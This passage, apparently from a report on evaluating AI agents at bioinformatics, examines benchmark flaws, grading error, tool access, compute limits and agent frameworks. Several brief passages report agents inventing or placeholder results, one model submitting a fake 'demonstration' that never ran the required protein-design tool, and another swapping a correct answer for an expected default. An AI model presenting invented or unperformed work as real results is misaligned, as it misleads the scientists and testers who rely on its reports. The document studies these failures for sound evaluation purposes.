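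Phylo therefore built BixBench-Verified-50 in February 2026. It sampled questions from the full set, reviewed them with experts and removed some of the faulty ones. According to the description of *BixBench-Verified-50*, 17 of the 50 remaining questions have new wording, a corrected answer or both. Phylo then ran the same four agents on both sets:

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 | Rise in points |
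|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

Phylo concludes that a meaningful share of the failures on the full set came from flaws in the benchmark. This is probably right, but the size of the rise is a poor measure of that share. Only 17 of the subset's 50 questions were revised, so the revisions could raise an agent's score by at most 34 points. Two agents gained more than that, and the excess must come from the choice of questions or from chance. The averages also do not show how much of the rise came from removing impossible questions, which corrects the benchmark, and how much came from removing hard ones, which only makes it easier. Running the agents on the same 50 questions in their original form would at least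 isolate the effect of the revisions. Some revisions also name the tool or method to use, so they remove a decision the agent would otherwise have to make, as well as the ambiguity.

The top agent in the table is Phylo's own, and it gained the most, though Edison Analysis gained almost as much.

By September 2026 the DeepAutonomy Team was reporting 82.4% for its agent on the original 205 questions. If that is correct, the agent matched all but 36 of the original answers. Some of the 169 answers it matched could still be wrong, because an agent can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the analyst or by having seen the answer before.

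The subset has faults of its own. In Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, a company examines the questions its agent, Axon, kept getting wrong. One came with a file of genetic variants that treated a bacterium as having two copies of its genome instead of one, and the expected answer could not be calculated from that file. Two others concerned how "essential" a gene is to a cell. The data give a gene a more negative score the more the cells depend on it, and Axon used the scores as they stood, while the answer key took the opposite sign. Mirror Physics reworded all three questions, and Axon then answered them correctly. The same sign convention caused the only miss in the best result on the subset, 49 out of 50 for GPT-5.5, which *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports. (The original study of 2025 had reported about 17 to 21% for the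 best agents on the full set.)

Phylo counts confusion about the direction of essentiality scores as a real gap in an agent's understanding, while Mirror Physics calls it an ambiguity in the question. Phylo has a point, since a biologist who knew the data set would probably flip the sign without being told. But Axon answered correctly once the question was reworded to spell out the convention, so it was able to do the analysis.

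Language models can help find such faults. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at Phylo, gave five models the question, reference solution, grading method and software setup for each of the 50 tasks and asked them to look for contradictions. The researchers split Phylo's 17 revisions into 24 separate issues, and the models together identified 83.3% of them exactly, for less than $15. The models also reported other possible faults, but without expert review, nobody knows how many were false alarms.

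### Credit for guessing

An agent allowed to retry can find the answer to a closed-choice question by elimination. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, but three guesses with feedback succeed 75% of the time. Shaked and Nagisetty saw OmicsBench agents working through the options this way. They had no count of how often it happened, but they excluded all 177 closed-choice subtasks from their analysis of retries.

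The overall scores still include the closed-choice subtasks. If each had four options and an agent got 60% right on the first try, ruling out wrong answers on retries would be enough to raise this to 87%. Because closed-choice subtasks make up 27% of the benchmark, the agent's average would rise by about 0.07 without any better analysis. The actual gains from retries were 0.09 to 0.13. Scores on the other subtasks also rose, so guessing doesn't explain all of the gains, and Shaked and Nagisetty describe them as an upper bound on how much feedback helps.

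Multiple choice can raise a score even without retries. In bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, the same agent scored 71.3% on BixBench-Verified-50 when it wrote its own answers and 90.0% when it had to pick from a list. It scored 85.1% when the list also let it decline to answer. Guessing does not explain the full rise of 18.7 points. An agent that knew 71.3% of the answers and guessed the rest from two options would score about 86%, and less with more options. The list must help in some other way, perhaps by showing the expected units, precision or sign. Multiple choice may therefore resolve some of the ambiguities described above while also giving unearned credit.

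Published scores on the subset are hard to compare for this reason. Mirror Physics reports 92.0% using multiple choice and a majority vote over five runs, or 89.2% without the vote. It notes that other developers often don't make clear which format they used.

### Answers from memory and invented data

Most of these benchmarks use published studies, so a model's training data may include the findings. The BixBench-Verified-50 download also includes notebooks with the finished reference analyses. It contains a canary, a unique string that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training data, but only if they search for it.

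Shaked and Nagisetty keep 94 of their 97 tasks private, which hides the questions and answer keys but not the papers behind them. Koch and colleagues chose 20 studies, 16 of them from 2025 or 2026. Their grading also helps protect against recall, because a model might remember the main gene from a paper but is unlikely to remember a matrix of 20,000 counts. Shorter files, such as a list of pathways, are easier to reconstruct from memory.

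An agent can answer some questions from general knowledge. In the kidney task, the agent must report the direction of change for four genes. One is VCAM1 itself, and two others make transport proteins typical of healthy kidney cells. An agent could get these three right without opening the data. That knowledge is a real capability and might matter in a risk assessment, but the question was meant to test data analysis.

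Agents also make up results. In BixBench3, invented or placeholder output was more common among the lowest-scoring attempts than among attempts overall, as one would expect if comparison with the published file catches most of it. In OmicsBench, such output made up 20% of the failure labels for xAI's Grok 4.3 and at most 7% for any other pair of model and framework.

Both analyses of OmicsBench failures covered only attempts that scored below 0.7. They would exclude correct answers that an agent had remembered or invented, so it is unknown how often such answers earned credit.

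### Failures of biology and failures to follow instructions

To find out why agents failed, Shaked and Nagisetty took every low-scoring attempt without feedback on a sample of 150 subtasks. Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and described how the answer came to differ from the key, and a program grouped similar descriptions. This gave 12 kinds of failure in five families, which cover 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the rest were too unusual to form a group. The ranges below are each family's share of the grouped attempts, across all models and frameworks except Grok 4.3:

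| What the agent did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted too much | 37–55% | Listed the same number of top genes for every group, when the task wanted the few that set each group apart |
| Used its own criterion | 22–34% | Added cut-offs that the task had not asked for |
| Used a different procedure | 10–16% | Counted genes as significant without correcting the p-values |
| Relied on prior knowledge | 3–15% | Added well-known marker genes that the data did not support |
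| Submitted too little | 4–12% | Filtered two data sets so strictly that they had almost no genes in common |

Few of these errors clearly show a poor understanding of biology. An agent that ranks genes by test score alone, and so fills a list of cell markers with genes that are active in every cell, has misunderstood what a marker is. Leaving p-values uncorrected is a statistical error. Biologists often add a cut-off on the size of a change, so an agent that adds one when the task states a single criterion has mainly failed to follow the instructions. A clearer prompt might prevent some of these errors, but it may not be enough to correct the misunderstanding about markers.

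The method cannot show whether the answer key was at fault, because Opus 5 was given the key and told not to use its own knowledge to decide what the key should have contained. If an agent chose a longer but equally defensible list of genes, the analysis would still record that the agent submitted too many. Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, although it saw the transcripts without model names.

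Judging by the published counts, about 9% of the failed attempts fell into two groups for tool outages. Shaked and Nagisetty left these groups out of the 12 kinds of failure because the agents were not to blame. If the benchmark averages still include those attempts, they are slightly too low.

*EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on the chemical marks and proteins that control gene activity, gives a clearer example of poor judgement. A manual review of GPT-5.5's runs found four evaluations in which the agent computed the right answer but then replaced it with a more familiar default or with what it expected from biology.

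### Measuring the grader's error

Experts can estimate how often a grader is wrong by grading a random sample of its passes and fails again, without knowing which is which. Let $p$ be the pass rate, $u$ the share of passes that the experts reject and $v$ the share of fails that they accept. The corrected rate is

$$p(1-u)+(1-p)v.$$

Suppose a model passes on 48% of its files, and experts review 100 passes and 100 fails. If they reject 5 of the passes and accept 25 of the fails, the corrected rate is 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.59, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 if the files are independent. A review of 25 files, split evenly, would give a margin of about 0.14.

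Reviewing only failed answers can never lower a score. Mirror Physics inspected only the questions Axon got wrong, so it could find credit that Axon was wrongly denied but not credit it was wrongly given. Reviewers should also sample outputs from several models. All 25 files in the BixBench3 review came from GLM 5.2, so the review could not have caught Opus 5's tendency to rename columns.

An audit outside biology found that automatic scoring made large errors in both directions. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses, some of which they should not complete because the data do not support them. Experts reviewed 60 cases without knowing the automatic scores. When the agent should have stopped, the automatic scorer gave 17% and the experts gave 50%, partly because the experts accepted alternatives that the scorer did not recognise. When the agent should have continued, the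 scorer gave 90% and the experts gave 75%. Three language models that judged the same work agreed only moderately with the experts.

Language models grade 20 of the 50 questions in BixBench-Verified-50. Checking that a model grades consistently does not show that its grades are correct, because it can make the same mistake each time. Shaked and Nagisetty had Opus 5 label 100 failed attempts twice and found good agreement between the two sets of labels (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they did not compare its labels with human ones.

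Experts need to see the transcript as well as the answer, since a remembered result can look exactly like a calculated one. Phylo's BiomniBench awards points for the decisions in the transcript, and Phylo also had human scientists do the tasks. In an early trial on 15 tasks, senior scientists from large drug companies scored 68.5, junior scientists 48.5 and the agent, Biomni Lab, 65.0. The agent's score was well short of full marks but close to expert performance under that rubric.

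## How tools, data access and computing limits affect the score

An agent can lose points for reasons unrelated to biology because of the machine it works on. Suppose that in the RNA analysis the test blocks all downloads and the worm genome isn't on the machine. The agent can't match any reads to the genome, so it can't produce the count matrix, the differential expression table or the list of pathways, and it scores zero.

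A missing statistics package lowers the score less. The agent still gets credit for the count matrix, and it can use another package or write the statistical test itself. But BixBench3's grader compares the agent's numbers with the published ones, and two sound packages seldom give identical p-values. Some genes will fall on the other side of the 0.05 cut-off, which changes the list of affected genes and perhaps the pathways. The agent may then fail on both files even though its analysis was reasonable. A grader that accepted any sound method would deduct nothing, so the effect of the missing package depends partly on the scoring.

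Some substitutions make the results wrong without producing an error message. An agent that uses an old version of the genome already on the machine can get a count matrix that looks normal but in which some genes are missing or have different names. Luebbert (2026) warns in *Paving the way for agents in biology* that taking gene positions from the wrong version can invalidate the biological interpretation.

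Whether an agent runs out of disk space or memory depends on how it works. Sequencing files arrive compressed, and an agent that unpacks them all at once and keeps every intermediate file can need several times the space of the original download. If the disk fills while a program is writing the matched reads, the program stops and may leave an incomplete file. Another agent on the same machine might handle one sample at a time, delete files it no longer needs and finish with space left. STAR, a common program for matching reads, takes about 30 GB of memory for a human genome, so an agent that starts five copies at once to save time will run out of memory on a machine with 128 GB.

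An agent's skill and the size of its machine can compensate for each other. If an agent loses points because its disk fills up, and the relevant user could easily rent a bigger one, the lost points are due to under-elicitation.

The RNA analysis rarely needs a graphics processor, because its programs run on ordinary processors. But AI models that predict or design proteins can run so slowly without one that the agent runs out of time.

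For BixBench3, Koch and colleagues had a language model label what went wrong in each attempt. Failures to set up the software were more common among the lowest-scoring attempts than among attempts overall. Quitting early and repeatedly retrying the same thing were most strongly linked to low scores, occurring in the lowest-scoring attempts at 2.0 and 2.2 times their overall rates. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, one quit early and none got stuck retrying. An agent that tries the same failing installation twenty times has met an obstacle and responded badly to it, and the labels don't show how much each contributed.

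### The same biology with and without code

A tester can estimate how much the need to use tools lowers a score by posing the same problem with and without them. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, does this with DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks for agents. DISSECT includes two matched pairs of tasks, which cover molecular biology and reasoning about biosecurity. The tasks in each pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires code. The paper describes DISSECT as, to the authors' knowledge, the first benchmark of biology agents to separate knowledge from tool use in this way.

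Several frontier models were tested on both versions. Some scored close to the maximum without code and close to the minimum with it, and the models' ranking could depend on the version.

Suppose Model A scores 95% on a biology test without code and 10% on the version with code, while Model B scores 75% and 50%. A tester who ran only the code version would conclude that A is weaker in biology than B, when it is stronger. The tester might then recommend more training in biology, although A mainly needs better tools or more practice with them. A biologist who can program could write the code from A's explanation and get something closer to 95%, while somebody who relied on the agent for all the code would get 10%.

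The paper calls its evidence for such collapses preliminary, and two pairs are too few to show how often collapses happen or how large they usually are. Requiring code also means the agent has to find the files, install packages and write its answer in the right format, so a fault in the test machine could look like an inability to program. The paper also reports that the presence of tools could make models refuse, which also lowers the score.

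Access to code tools sometimes hurt performance on tasks that depended heavily on reasoning. Adding configurations to the set $A$ never lowers $C(A)$, but a tester who drops the configuration without tools when adding one with tools may miss the model's best result.

### Why testers restrict access

An agent with open web access could find the published study behind a task and copy the answer. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tests how much of a score remains when the tester hides the name of a gene, drug or study but leaves the evidence in place. In the tasks it audited, the name made little difference when the prompt supplied the evidence the agent needed, but mattered when it did not. Leaks should therefore be a bigger concern for questions that provide little data than for analyses that start from the full set of sequencing reads. Removing web access prevents the agent from looking up the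 answer, but the model may still remember it.

Safety and reproducibility are also reasons to limit access. An agent with a command line and an open network can reach computers outside the test and perhaps damage them. Online databases and software change, so the same agent could get a different score a month later.

Shaked and Nagisetty chose the strictest option for OmicsBench, with every run in its own container (a sealed-off software environment) and no network access. This prevents online lookups and keeps conditions constant, but an agent can use only the programs and reference files that the testers included, plus whatever it can write itself. The selection was broad, and agents used 103 specialised packages across the benchmark, with a median of 2 to 9 per task depending on the model and framework. That count leaves out any packages they looked for and did not find.

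An agent that cannot reach a database may also answer from memory. Grok 4.3 did this in half of its grouped failures, compared with at most 7% for any other pair of model and framework. But all the agents lacked network access, so the restriction alone does not explain why Grok did this so much more often.

Testers can avoid the download problem by supplying the reference files. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of ten bioinformatics tasks, gives the agent the reference data with the prompt and the input. An unreachable server then doesn't lower the agent's score, but the tasks no longer test whether the agent can pick the right version of a genome.

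As a compromise, Koch and colleagues route all web traffic in BixBench3 through a gateway that always admits package collections and other routine software sites. For anything else, the agent submits an address with a justification, and a language model decides whether to allow access. Agents can install most of the software they lack this way, but the test now depends on another fallible judge, which could block a file the agent needs or admit a page that contains the answer.

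Testers can also leave the network open and check for lookups. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tests prompts that give the model a profession, did this with 60 problems from BioMysteryBench. A program scanned the agents' tool calls for search-engine queries and for accession numbers, the codes that identify data sets in public databases. The testers disqualified any run that attempted a lookup. This rule gives agents full access to software and manuals, but testers lose the disqualified runs, and the scan could miss an agent that went straight to a paper's web address.

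The tests also differ greatly in the size of their data:

| Test | Web connection | Input data per task |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench3 | Screened | 7 to 241 GB |
| OmicsBench | None | 365 KB to 8.4 GB |
| BioMysteryBench problems in *Scientific Agents* | Open, with lookups disqualified | Under 500 MiB (about 0.5 GB) |

The largest OmicsBench data set is barely bigger than the smallest in BixBench3, so a full disk is a much smaller risk in OmicsBench.

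### Large data sets on a fixed machine

BixBench3 used the same kind of machine for every task, regardless of data size. The largest input is 241 GB, which takes up nearly half of the 500 GB disk before the agent has unpacked or matched anything. Models averaged 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB of raw data, compared with 0.36 on the rest.

Koch and colleagues included a study only if they judged that its analysis would run within 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors and 500 GB of storage. They also ran some of the models on each task during development and corrected problems with the prompt, the data or the grading. These steps make it less likely that any task was impossible. But an analysis that fits within the limits when everything goes right may exceed them if an agent makes a mistake, keeps the old files and has to start the matching again.

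Large tasks may also be hard for reasons unrelated to size. Models did worst on studies in neuroscience and cell biology. If those studies also tend to have the largest files, 20 tasks are too few to reliably separate the effects of field and file size.

Only a test that varies the machine can show how much of the score gap between large and small tasks comes from the machine and how much from the models. Suppose a tester reran all 20 tasks with four times the disk and memory. If the average rose from 0.10 to 0.30 on the large tasks and from 0.36 to 0.38 on the small ones, the gap would shrink from 0.26 to 0.08. Disk and memory would then account for 0.18 of the original gap. If neither average changed, disk and memory would not explain the gap, although the time limit still might.

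A tester could also give the agent a tenth of the reads and rebuild the answer key from the same tenth. The scientific steps would stay the same, so a higher score would show that the size of the data set affects performance. The tester would still need the larger machine to tell whether the full data set was too large for the original machine or for the model to manage.

### A tool that made a large difference

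Luebbert and her colleagues tested agents with and without a particular tool. Their benchmark, VirBench, has 120 requests for records from NCBI Virus, a public database of virus sequences. People checked by hand how many records each request should return. A person can set all the necessary filters on the database's web page, but no single programming interface offers them all, so an agent has to combine several interfaces.

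Six agents working without the tool had average accuracies between 16.9% and 91.3%. They missed records when a search returned too many to fetch at once, and kept wrong ones when they misapplied a filter. For one request with 266 matching records, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 records in three tries.

Such errors can ruin the rest of an analysis. Luebbert's team used the records from that request to estimate when a virus outbreak began. Records they collected by hand gave January 2014, in line with earlier research, but one of the agent's incomplete sets gave 1922.

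The team then gave the agents gget virus, a program it had developed with NCBI researchers for this kind of request. Every agent scored above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. The weakest agent gained more than 73 percentage points, while the strongest could have gained at most 8.4. Comparing the agents without the tool therefore greatly exaggerates the differences a user with the tool would see.

The size of the gain is specific to this case, because the same team wrote the requests and built the tool to answer them. But the gain is in accuracy, not just in agreement with the tool, because VirBench uses hand-checked counts. This avoids grading a tool with answers it produced, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against.

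In one of the 360 runs in which GPT-5.5 was not given gget virus, it found the tool by itself and used it. No other run produced a correct answer to that question. An agent with open web access can evidently find a missing tool as well as a leaked answer, so a tester who wants to measure a tool's effect has to check that the comparison group did not find the tool.

### A platform that made little difference

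*Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, September 2026) reported almost no effect from a far larger collection of tools. Galaxy is a workbench that gives biologists thousands of analysis programs and powerful computers to run them on. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) in the same framework on 160 tasks from three benchmarks. Each model attempted every task three times using Galaxy and three times writing its own code, for a total of 3,840 runs.

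| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The largest difference, about 4 of the 120 runs in each setup, is on WorkflowBench, which the researchers built from Galaxy's own collection of workflows. CompBioBench consists of separate problems, and models take 11 to 18 minutes on average to finish one, according to Koch and colleagues. In one problem, the agent gets a single-cell data set and has to work out the proportions of the species in it and which tissue each came from.

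These results do not show that tools are unimportant, because the agents without Galaxy could still write and run programs. The experiment therefore compares two well-equipped setups. They also overlapped, since Galaxy lets users define their own tools with custom code, and agents did this in about 30 to 40% of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the related point that a task cannot measure a tool's effect if the agent completes the task without using the tool. An agent that writes its own code inside Galaxy is using the platform, but its work may differ little from that of an agent outside it.

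High scores also left little room for improvement. When agents did fail, Qiu and colleagues usually saw a mix of missing biological knowledge and technical mistakes. Most agents struggled, for example, to find the odd one out among ten sequence files, because they did not think of useful analyses and ran the ones they tried badly. More programs would not necessarily help with either problem. (The researchers published their results on Galaxy's website, and the project benefits if agents can use its platform well.)

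Equal averages can also hide tasks that only one setup solves. Suppose each setup solves 87 of 100 problems. If both fail on the same 13, a user with access to both gains nothing. But if 80 problems are solvable in both setups, 7 only in Galaxy and 7 only with the agent's own code, the two together solve 94. A tester who ran either one alone would understate what that user could get by 7 points, even though the averages are identical. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the success rates of the two setups on task $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages over $n$ tasks, then

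$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(a_i,b_i)\ \ge\ \max(\bar a,\bar b).$$

The two sides are equal only if one setup is at least as good as the other on every task.

The left-hand side is optimistic because it assumes that the user knows which setup to choose for each task. Testers can also easily overestimate it from a few attempts. Two identical setups will seem to solve different tasks if each succeeds only some of the time, so a tester should repeat the runs on any task where the setups appear to differ. Qiu and colleagues report averages in their article but link to a website with the full results, which might make this comparison possible.

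Galaxy and gget virus can both be useful but affect a score very differently. gget virus does a specific job that most of the agents did badly by themselves, whereas Galaxy's programs mostly did work that the agents could already do with their own code. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* similarly found that performance in chemistry and materials science depended critically on how well the available tools matched the task.

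### Specialised biological models as tools

Biologists also use AI models trained on large biological data sets, for example to predict a protein's structure or design a new protein. These models are often hard to operate without expertise, so an agent that can run them for a novice might make both useful research and misuse easier.

In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating biological tools. To test choice, they wrote 61 questions and asked each one with and without a list of 53 tools. Of the 61, 32 asked for a tool with a certain function, and the other 29 described a design goal that carried some risk. With the list, six of the seven agents scored above 80% on the questions about function. On the design-goal questions, many scores were between roughly 30% and 70%.

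Refusals and safety filters caused part of this drop, but accuracy was also lower on the questions the agents answered. The two sets contained different questions, not the same ones with and without context, so the drop may partly reflect harder questions. A matched design like DISSECT's would have avoided this problem.

Choosing a tool is also a different skill from running one someone else chose. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, acribbs argues that a model can be excellent at one skill and poor at another, which a single average hides.

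Lee and colleagues tested operation with two tools, one that makes predictions about changes to proteins and one that designs proteins. Each agent received the tool's code and had to demonstrate the tool's basic functions, with ten attempts per setting. Agents that attempted these tasks could often complete them, but few did so every time. Their failures often resulted from a single mistake in handling data or in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely attempted the tasks involving viral proteins, because they refused or a filter blocked them.

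Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, and on one task they did worse as the prompts became more detailed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra details did not address the agents' mistakes and may have distracted them from data they needed. Lee and colleagues also think a person who checked the work and asked questions could prevent many of the failures, even without knowing the tool, but they did not test this.

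Grok 4.3 often gave up on the protein design tool when it found that the machine had no graphics processor, even though its instructions stated that ordinary processors were enough and other agents completed the task on them. It usually then submitted a "demonstration" in simple Python code that never called the tool. This was its most common failure with that tool, and Lee and colleagues expect that a short follow-up message from a user could have corrected it. Adding a graphics processor would probably have prevented the failure too, but a tester who saw the score rise could then wrongly conclude that the task needed more computing power.

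The agents also had different web search tools. Some developers offer one designed for their own models, while the open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) had to use Google's search service. Lee and colleagues judged from the transcripts that this difference had an extremely minor effect on the operation tasks, because the files they supplied already contained the necessary information.

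Lee and colleagues used the smallest model in the protein design family, which can run without a graphics processor. Better-equipped users could run more powerful versions. The test also left out the later steps of a real design project, such as filtering many candidates, and the researchers did not check whether any of the proteins would work. The test therefore measured how well the agents could operate a tool at a basic level, not what a well-funded team could design with their help.

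## How the agent framework affects the score

Two testers who give the same model the same data, programs and machine can still get different scores if they use different agent frameworks. The framework controls what the model sees at each turn, how it can act and when the run ends.

### The parts of a basic framework

Koch and colleagues built the BixBench3 framework with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The framework has few parts beyond those every framework needs, and each part can fail when a run lasts for hours.

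The core of the framework is the usual loop of model replies and tool calls, in a form known as ReAct. If matching the worm sequencing reads to the genome takes three hours, the agent can wait, or it can run the program in the background and check on it, though each check uses a turn. The BixBench3 prompt includes an instruction not to check more often than necessary. If a command fails, a plain loop lets the agent resend it unchanged, even two hundred times.

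One of the agent's five tools is a persistent command line, so a folder chosen in one command still applies in the next. But one stuck command, such as an installer waiting for someone to type "yes", can block every command after it. A program may also print a hundred thousand lines of progress reports. If the framework passes them all on, they crowd out the rest of the conversation, but if it shortens them, it may cut the error message on the last line.

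When the conversation fills 90% of the context window (the text a model can take in at once), the framework replaces it with a shorter version. Long runs depend heavily on this step, since the average attempt used about 147,000 tokens per turn and a 200,000-token window reaches the 90% mark at 180,000. The shorter version may leave out something the agent needs later. In the worm task, it might record that the agent had found the changed genes but omit the rule that a gene must change at least twofold in both mutants. Unless the agent rereads its instructions, it could build the remaining files on the wrong list of genes, and readers couldn't identify the cause from the score.

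The cap of 5,000 messages can also cut a run short. A turn normally adds at least two messages, the model's reply and the tool's result, so the cap allows roughly 2,500 turns. One of the lower-scoring models averaged 1,894 turns, or about 3,800 messages, so some of its attempts may have hit the cap.

The "submit" tool permanently ends the run, so an agent that mistakenly calls it before finishing can leave half the required files missing. With a few lines of code, a framework could check the output folder against the list of required files and have the agent continue if any are missing.

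### Reading the failure labels

These weaknesses match the two BixBench3 failure labels most strongly linked to low scores, premature termination and repetitive retry loops. Each was about twice as frequent in the lowest-scoring attempts as overall. Premature termination covers agents that ran out of turns or time as well as agents that declared the work finished too soon. A repetitive retry loop means the agent repeated much the same failing command without diagnosing the fault or changing approach. The file check would catch early submissions, and the framework could also count identical failures, interrupt the agent after, say, three, and ask it what went wrong.

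The labels do not prove that either remedy would raise scores. An attempt gets the first label only if a required file is missing, which is an automatic fail, so that label is linked to low scores partly by definition. GPT-5.5, which assigned the labels, also saw the grades and may have looked harder for faults in attempts that scored badly. If an agent repeats a command because it does not know how to fix the error, interrupting it saves tokens but does not produce the file. Koch and colleagues ran all 13 models in the same framework, so they have no attempts with either remedy to compare.

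Evidence from other frameworks suggests that the model is often at least part of the problem. In a manual check of some runs, *BioAgent Bench* found that certain open-weight models were more likely to get stuck in loops or stop early, while frontier models more often recovered. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 146 short problems about spatial data. All 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit failed, and all came from xAI's two Grok models. The Grok models averaged about seven formatting errors per problem, whereas GPT-5.2 made none. After checking by hand, Workman and colleagues blamed the models' reasoning, not the framework's instructions. Still, a framework that expected a different format might have suited Grok better.

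Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, separate finishing a run from succeeding at the task. Let $V$ be the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can read, and $Q$ the average score of those runs. If all other runs count as zero, the overall score is

$$J=V\times Q.$$

Suppose the share of runs that produce a valid answer, $V$, is 0.6, and those runs score 0.6 on average. If invalid runs score zero, the overall score is 0.36. A better framework that raises $V$ to 0.9 would raise the overall score to 0.54 if the additional valid runs score as well as the others, but only to 0.39 if they are mostly on hard tasks and average 0.1.

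In LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?*, Claude Opus 5 started an average of 4.5 background jobs per run on long tasks. All three runs that hit the six-hour limit ended with the agent waiting for a background job that never returned a result. In one, the agent had stopped checking because it expected a monitor to deliver the results. A framework that restarts the agent whenever a job ends or crashes might fix this, but the gain would be small. When LatchBio left out every SpatialBench-Long run without an answer, Opus 5's pass rate rose only from 25.0% to 27.8%.

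### What richer frameworks add

A richer framework handles things that a basic one leaves to the model. It may have the model write a plan first, or divide the work among several agents, with one writing code and another checking it. It may keep notes outside the conversation so they aren't lost when the conversation is shortened, or give the model biological tools and instructions for using them.

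*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes Biomni, a biomedical research agent with a planner and a prepared environment of 150 specialised tools, 59 databases and 105 software packages. The agent makes a plan, runs code, inspects the results and revises the plan until it reaches the goal. An agent in BixBench3 has to install most of the specialised programs itself, so a prepared environment could save it many turns and some failed installations.

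A large collection of tools and databases also makes it harder for an agent to choose among them. Biomni therefore starts with a "retriever", a language model that picks the relevant ones before the planning begins. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports a test of Biomni with and without the retriever on 12 open-ended questions about single-cell data. Without it, the average score of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 2.15 to 1.56 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that of Qwen3-235B fell from 1.92 to 1.80. *HeurekaBench* calls both drops significant, but only the first is convincing, because the second is within the variation between runs.

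The test shows that Biomni works better with its retriever, but not that Biomni works better than a basic framework, which doesn't have to choose among 150 tools.

*Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) describes similar tests on general-purpose frameworks. Performance fell when the testers removed the external tools. Without a planning step, the agents needed many more rounds of interaction, and without a step for reflecting on their own work, they struggled to finish even simple tasks. Removing the rules for turn-taking between agents did not change the success rate.

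Newer models sometimes save notes and intermediate results without being prompted. LatchBio saw Opus 5 save intermediate results to disk and read them back when needed, and in one run the model also kept a file of notes. Any framework with a command line and a disk gives such a model a memory outside the conversation, so a dedicated notebook tool may add little. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tools for recording their thoughts and hypotheses, and found that the tools had little effect on the agents' behaviour.

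Extra instructions can also lower an agent's score. *BioAgent Bench* tested GPT-5.2 with between about 800 and 1,900 words of related but useless text added to its prompts. The share of steps it completed fell by 28 percentage points on average, and in three of the ten tasks it fell from 100% to zero. However, GPT-5.2 attempted each task only once in this condition, and in one task the share rose by 75 points. The instructions in a biology framework are presumably more useful than that text, but a framework that loads all of them for every task will include many that do not apply.

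### One model in several frameworks

Measuring a framework's effect requires holding the model fixed, which some prominent comparisons do not do. On BixBench-Verified-50, Biomni Lab scored 23.4 points higher than Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, but Phylo did not name the model inside Biomni Lab, so the difference could come from the model, the framework or both.

*ToolUniverse* (2025), which describes a platform of scientific tools, has the same problem with the opposite result. It reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both using the platform, beat Biomni on every subtask of Biomni's own test. However, it uses Biomni's self-reported scores rather than rerunning Biomni with those two models. *ToolUniverse* also compares each agent with and without the platform, and finds a gain. That comparison holds the model fixed, but it measures the effect of the tools, not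 of the agent framework.

Workman and colleagues provide the clearest biological example of a large effect. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 three times on each problem in each of three frameworks. It scored 38.4% in a basic framework, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in LatchBio's own framework. The framework could matter more than the model, since the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.1% in Claude Code, higher than Opus 4.5 in the basic framework.

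LatchBio's framework differed from the others in its tools, prompts, control flow and execution environment, so it is unclear which of these helped. LatchBio also wrote the benchmark, so its framework may suit these problems unusually well. On quality-control problems, the score rose from 21.7% in the basic framework to 55.8% in LatchBio's. Many models did badly on these problems because they used cut-offs meant for another kind of data, so a few lines of advice about cut-offs might account for part of the gain.

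Which part of the framework caused the difference matters less to a tester who wants to know what Opus 4.5 could do for a well-equipped user. If that user could build a framework as good as LatchBio's, the test in the basic framework had an elicitation gap of about 23 points.

*BioAgent Bench*, from January 2026, concludes that frontier models can complete multi-step pipelines without elaborate scaffolding. Its testers used three general-purpose frameworks: Codex CLI from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic and the open-source OpenCode. Opus 4.5 completed between 93% and 100% of the steps in all three. These are the completion rates for the nine models that ran in both Codex CLI and OpenCode:

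| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 65.7% | 80.5% |
| Devstral | 47.9% | 65.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.0% | 62.9% |

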